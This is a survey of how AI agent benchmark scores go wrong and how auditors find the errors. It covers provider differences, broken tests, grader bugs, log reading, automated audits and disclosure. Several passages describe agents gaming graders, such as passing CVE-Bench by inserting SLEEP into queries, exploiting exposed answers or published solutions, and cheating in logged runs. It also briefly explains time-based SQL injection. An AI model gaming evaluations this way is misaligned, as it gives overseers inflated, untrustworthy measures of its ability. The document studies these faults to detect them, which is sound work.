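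Moonshot AI found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it has an interest in this finding, but it published most of its tests so that others can check a provider. Some of these tests cover tool calls, which depend on a template that puts messages and tool descriptions in the format the model learned in training. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the model-hosting software project vLLM, advises Kimi K2 users to get a version with a corrected template. A provider that uses the old template could make the model look bad at using tools.

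*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers also differ in speed and in how much text they let a model take in at once. A lower text limit ends mini-SWE-agent's runs sooner, and a slow provider leaves an agent time for fewer steps on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the February leaderboard, MiniMax M2.5 was one point behind the leader, so a different provider might have changed which model came first.

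Smyth and colleagues used a single provider throughout each run and published each provider's results separately. This shows how results differ between providers, but a provider's name does not fully identify what a tester used. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, Anthropic matched the Terminal-Bench score that Google reported for it. By April, Anthropic could no longer reproduce either Google's result or its own earlier one, and it left Gemini out of the comparison it ran with longer time limits.

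## What the cases share and how such errors are found

In most of the cases below, the error came to light because someone outside the team that ran the benchmark checked it.

| Case | What was wrong or unequal | Effect on scores | Effect on ranking | Who found it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strict tests | Tests require details the task never states | Too low by up to 33 to 60 tasks of 500 | 28 of 30 agents change rank | OpenAI's engineers read tasks; Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests and re-graded patches |
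| SWE-bench Verified, weak tests | Tests miss bugs | Too high by 14.6 points on average | All 30 agents move, but neighbours swap no more than by chance | Yu, Cao and colleagues added tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27% to 34% of tasks are broken | Too low from strict tests, too high from weak ones | Not measured | OpenAI used an automatic filter, then two reviews |
| WebArena | Text matching rejects valid replies | Too low by 4 to 24 points | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL swap places | People graded passes and failures again |
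| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed | Too low by 28 points for one agent | Not measured | Zhu and colleagues compared the checks with the current sites |
| TAU-bench airline | An empty reply passes 38% of tasks | Too high, by an unknown amount for real agents | A do-nothing agent beats a GPT-4o agent | Zhu and colleagues tried a do-nothing agent |
| KernelBench | The grader tests one input shape | Too high by about 31 points | Not measured | Zhu and colleagues re-examined published kernels |
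| CORE-Bench Hard | Unsuitable scaffold and strict grading | Too low: 42% became 95% | Four Claude models change order with the scaffold | Carlini of Anthropic tried another scaffold and reported grading errors |
| HAL, airline tasks | The grader skipped half of one scaffold's conversations | Too low by 13 points | A 13-point gap between scaffolds disappears | Liu re-graded saved logs |
| τ²-bench airline | Success criteria changed between versions | −7 to +2.5 points | Two models swap places | Liu graded old conversations under the new criteria |
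| TAU-bench airline, few-shot agent | One agent had worked examples, some from the test | −16 to +22 points against the zero-shot agent | GPT-4.1 rises from eighth to second | HAL's team searched the logs |
| GPT-5 launch | 23 of 500 tasks are missing | Between 3.5 points too high and 1.1 too low | GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is undecided | OpenAI listed the tasks in a footnote |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Machines had different memory limits | Up to 6 points | Not measured | Anthropic changed only the limit |
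| SWE-bench list, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex is absent | None | First place is uncertain | Willison noticed the gap |

### Which errors change a ranking

The faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 affected agents about equally and barely changed the ranking, whereas almost all of HAL's missing verdicts were on one scaffold. Even when the ranking barely changes, faults waste money. Buchanan and colleagues calculated that 28.8% of the tokens agents used in failed attempts at the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks went into work that the new version shows to be solvable.

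The same grader can make larger errors on one model than on another. WebArena's text matching lowered Claude 3.7's score by about six times as many points as Qwen's, probably because the two models word their replies differently.

Faults in tasks and faults in software also require different searches. A careful reader can find a faulty task by comparing its instructions, tests and reference solution, and the fault usually affects only that task. A software fault can change hundreds of verdicts at once, and it may appear only when a particular scaffold is used with a particular evaluation harness. The agent's tools can be faulty too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared the tools' descriptions with their code in four benchmarks. In MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, the function for writing to a record changes nothing.

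Any reader could see that OpenAI had left out 23 tasks, because it named them, but nobody could have worked out a memory limit from a leaderboard. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a typical failure. They had two reports on SWE-bench Verified with scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and after an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which to cite. The scaffolds differed, and the official scaffold's version label had changed in the meantime.

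### Do-nothing agents and reference solvers

A do-nothing agent submits an empty answer to every task. It should score zero, so every pass means the task or the grader is faulty. Benchmark builders can also run other agents that should fail, such as one that sends the customer the whole database or one that overwrites the test files. The check takes almost no effort, but it finds only passes that require no real work. It would have missed the KernelBench error, because those kernels computed the right result for one input shape.

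A reference solver carries out a known solution with the agent's own tools and should score 100%. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated scenes, includes a task only if such a program completes it through the same interface the agents use. This check catches dead links, missing software and machines with too little memory.

However, a reference solver can't reveal that a test is too strict, because even an overly strict test accepts the reference solution. The SWE-bench team had run the developer's fix for every task, including those that OpenAI later judged flawed. A person who solves the task without seeing the reference solution is a better check. The *SCOPER* team had ten people attempt its tasks with the same images, tools and step limits as the models.

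### Second opinions on saved work

People who re-check only failures will miss false passes, and vice versa. The errors they find also depend on which agents' runs they read. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which repaired a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, examined the failures of only one agent and acknowledges that other agents might have exposed other faults.

A useful sample can be small. If a share q of the verdicts is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen verdicts are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%. So if a reviewer reads 59 random verdicts and agrees with them all, an error rate above 5% is unlikely. Each agent's passes and failures need separate samples.

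Even long reviews miss errors. According to *every benchmark is broken*, a blog post about auditing Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a language model, each task had received an average of three hours of human review. The builders had also had an agent try to cheat on every task. The maintainers still had to repair nearly a third of the tasks later.

Stronger tests find incorrect work that the old tests passed. They can run on saved patches, so nobody has to pay to run the agent again. However, they may also reject correct work. Any claim about rankings also needs a control, like the random deletions that Dong, Zhan and Hu used.

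Re-grading saved attempts shows how much of a score depends on the grading rule. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) re-graded published outputs from several benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, the same results gave a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On TAU-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed. Re-grading can't show what an agent would have done with more memory, a different prompt or clearer instructions.

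In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) combined re-grading with three other checks on 108 professional tasks. They traced where each value in an answer came from, compared the agent's claim of success with the outcome, and ran each task five times. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived all four checks. Some passes scored zero when they reran the benchmark's own grader on the same output.

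The repetition check is strict because it requires all five runs to land in the same band (pass, partial or fail). An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five times in a row. On Terminal-Bench, where 42.2% of 180 passes survived, instability was the main reason for rejection, so many of the rejected passes may have been genuine. An agent's average over hundreds of tasks can also be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary.

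### Reruns and controlled changes

Running every agent in one setup removes the differences that come with copied scores. HAL made this practical by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. But a shared setup doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as HAL's own airline results show.

Finding out why two scores differ requires changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. Anthropic did this with memory limits. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) applies the idea to scaffolds. It lists decisions such as whether to retry a failed call, remove duplicates or fetch the next page of results, and records whether the scaffold or the model makes each one. A modified scaffold then leaves all of them to the model. If the scaffold was making these decisions, the original score shouldn't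 be credited to the model alone.

Changing one setting at a time can miss factors that matter only together, as scaffold and time limit did on Terminal-Bench. With five settings that have two values each, this method takes six runs, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 32.

### Reading the logs

The methods above mostly start from a result, while a log shows how the agent reached it, including whether it repaired the software, found the answer online or gave up because a tool was missing. Kirgis and colleagues collected errors that evaluators had found by reading logs. One was a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Logs also distinguish failures that receive the same score, such as a small syntax error and the deletion of an entire branch of a project's code.

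They give four rules for reading logs:

1. Decide what the analysis is meant to test. A search for rare, dangerous actions must avoid missing any, while an estimate of how often something happens must also avoid false alarms.
2. Make sure the log contains everything needed to judge the behaviour, including the agent's full instructions.
3. Write down how to classify the behaviour, and compare the resulting labels with human labels on logs that played no part in writing the rules.
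4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures before drawing conclusions. If agents cheat only in runs that fail, cheating has not inflated the score.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on TAU-bench's airline tasks with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and on which stronger models did relatively worse. Two judge models then read the conversations, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

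The paper concludes that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. The average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that were kept, so it must have been 1.6% on the 25 that were removed (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Removing half the tasks roughly doubles the score if agents almost never pass those tasks, whether they are faulty or just hard. The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the manual check and from another research group that had separately found many of the same problems.

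Benchmark builders can read agent transcripts before release. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several leading agents on each new healthcare task and checks the transcripts for shortcuts, such as a grading script left where the agent can open it, and for questions with more than one reasonable answer. It redesigns tasks that have either problem.

Logs also have limits. They rarely show whether a model remembered an answer from training, and they are misleading when they are incomplete or contain someone else's actions, as HAL's did.

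### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned many of these checks into a list of 43 items for benchmark builders and users. Ten concern task validity, such as whether the builders clear old data between tasks, prevent the agent from accessing the answers and freeze the environment at release. Twenty concern outcome validity and depend on the type of grader. A text-matching rule, for example, should accept equivalent wording, account for the word "not" and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. The other 13 cover reporting, including statistical significance, baselines and the likely effect of known flaws.

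Researchers applied the list to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, TAU-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and KernelBench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

These counts show that flaws are common but not how large they are. Each item is worth one point, whether it concerns a missing baseline or a bug that lets an agent score 100% without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks for their popularity and to cover different kinds of task, so the sample is not random.

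CVE-Bench is an example of the list in use. Its agents attack web applications that have real security flaws, and a grader checks whether the attack worked. In one type of attack, a time-based SQL injection, the attacker adds a command to a database query that makes the database pause if some condition is true. The delay tells the attacker whether it was. The grader only looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. This error overstated performance by 32.5%.

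In another type of attack, the agent has to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed this test every time, which was suspicious. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, and the agent could send one directly because it was on the same network. After the team blocked outside requests, success rates fell by 10%.

Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs together lowered the overestimate by 33 percentage points. That is less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because some attempts had benefited from both faults. Testing with a do-nothing agent would not have revealed either fault, because an agent had to take some action to trigger each one, though it did not have to carry out the attack.

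### Audits by language models

Going through 43 items by hand is slow, so several groups have automated the search. *AgentSuite* describes COBA (component-based benchmark auditing), which divides a task into the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. COBA then uses fixed rules and a language model to look for mismatches between these parts. Its developers report that it closely matches expert reviewers and finds problems that people struggle to catch.

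In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the problems found by a similar tool, BenchGuard, with those found by human experts. The experts had revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark to address 24 separate problems. The best single model found 13 of these (54%), and five models together found 20 (83%). The audit by all five cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes.

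The models and the experts missed different things. In one task, the reference program left out two samples, an exclusion the instructions did not mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not marked it. The models did worse where a problem depended on the conventions of the field, and none spotted an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio".

BenchGuard also produced many findings of little value. Tu and colleagues sorted through 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions and judged 24 of them strong candidates for real faults. The 24 included duplicates and covered only five distinct possible faults. The sorting took less than an hour, so the tool is a practical source of leads, but its findings shouldn't be used to remove tasks automatically. The experts' revisions came from Phylo, a company that employs some of BenchGuard's developers, although Tu and colleagues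 say the experts worked independently of the tool.

Differences in format between benchmarks also make errors harder to find. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses one agent to download a benchmark's files and arrange them in a standard form, and a second to look for faults.

Tools that read only task files would probably catch a test that requires a function name the task doesn't state, but they would be unlikely to catch HAL's missing verdicts, because that fault was not in the tasks.

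### The protocol-validity audit

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues examined how often agents earn a score in a way the benchmark's builders did not intend. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the ability being tested to succeed. The protocol includes everything the agent can see, change or learn from while it works.

The audit requires evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent has not inflated its score if it opens a hidden answer file but ignores it, or if it copies the answers and still gets zero.

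One task is to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The task description refers to a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out that published network and received full marks. Its log shows no sign of a search. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is used to claim. The answer is correct, but it is little evidence that the agent can discover algorithms.

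A language model proposes each finding and must point to the lines in the log that support it. Software then checks that those lines exist and that the grader gave credit. Where a score without the shortcut is available, Shao and colleagues calculate the difference:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

Auditors examined 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. They report that agents had access to shortcuts and used them in 67.0% of logs from the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7% of tasks in AutoLab. In paired comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so the shortcut accounted for much or all of the score. These comparisons cover only cases where the auditors had already found a shortcut, so the range is not an estimate of how inflated agent scores are in general.

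### What papers and software disclose

An audit of this kind needs records that many publications leave out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read 12 well-known benchmark papers and their code pages. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for disclosing the benchmark version and tasks, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the agents or gave a fixed fingerprint for the container. Without that fingerprint, someone who downloads the container later under the same name may get different software.

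In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, the scaffold category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, raises the agent papers' mean. Without that category, the mean would fall to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the category lowers the mean.

One person did all the scoring, and some of the decisions look inconsistent. For example, the SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state the decoding method and the number of attempts, and both omit the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got half a point for model settings and AgentBench got a full point. A second rater could easily change individual scores, but probably not the zeros for cost. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later announcements that claim records on them.

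Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular software projects for training and evaluating agents. None reported, next to the main score, how many runs had failed to finish, produced an error or been skipped. Most dropped such runs without showing how many, and others counted them as ordinary results or mentioned them only in a log.

Different scoring rules can produce different scores from the same runs. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and loses 10 to crashes scores 60% if crashes count as failures and 67% if the software drops them. Masters and colleagues list 37 cases in which two programs would report different success rates, costs or times for comparable work. They propose publishing each score with a "rollout card" that contains the full record of the runs, the rules used to score them, and a list of what those rules left out.

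### Errors and costs of auditing

Most large audits use judge models, which also make mistakes. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Raw agreement can be misleading because two judges who each mark 90% of attempts as failures at random will agree 82% of the time.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. This is plausible, but it has to be tested for each behaviour, as their third rule requires. Sediqin and colleagues use models only to label evidence, by a majority of three votes, and use fixed rules to reach the verdict. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. Votes from one model probably share many errors, so the benefit is smaller.

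Another objection is that auditors look hardest at results that surprise them. OpenAI began with tasks its own model failed, and CORE-Bench's maintainers corrected only the leading agent's results. In the table at the start, auditors who studied failures often found scores too low, while those who studied passes often found them too high. This selective checking makes the corrected totals unreliable, even though the individual errors are real. The remedy is to draw passes and failures at random from every agent and hide the agents' names from the reviewers.

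Full disclosure also takes time and money. A single full run of ELT-Bench takes several days and costs hundreds of dollars, but publishing records of runs that have already happened is far cheaper. To save the settings after every run, Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source agent projects.

More seriously, published logs contain tasks and often solutions, which may end up in the training data of later models. Rollout cards therefore let the publisher remove parts of a record or restrict access, as long as the card states what is missing. Encryption like HAL's would not stop a determined developer. Restricting logs to approved evaluators protects the tasks better, but then everyone else has to trust those evaluators.

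### Checking one state-of-the-art claim

Someone who wants to check a claim that agent A has beaten agent B can start with the published information and stop as soon as the claim fails:

1. Write down the model, scaffold, prompt, effort setting, number of attempts, benchmark version and date for both scores. If B's score is a copy, find the original.
2. Count the tasks behind each score. Treat missing and ungraded tasks first as all failed and then as all passed. If the two agents' ranges overlap, the lead is undecided.
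3. Compare the lead with its standard error, using task-by-task results if they exist.
4. Look for known faults in that version of the benchmark, and for a later version that repairs them.
5. Run a do-nothing agent and the reference solutions. The first should score zero and the second 100%.
6. Draw about 60 passes and 60 failures at random from each agent, or all of them if there are fewer. Hide the names and have two people judge the work. If the grader's error rates differ between the agents, correct each score separately.
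7. Search A's logs for copied answers, and B's for crashes, missing tools and time limits.
8. Run B again with A's model, machine and limits. If the claim is about the model instead of the scaffold, run both models in at least two scaffolds.

The first four steps take only a few hours and need no computing budget. When one agent leads by one or two points, these steps will often show that the published evidence is insufficient to determine which agent is better.
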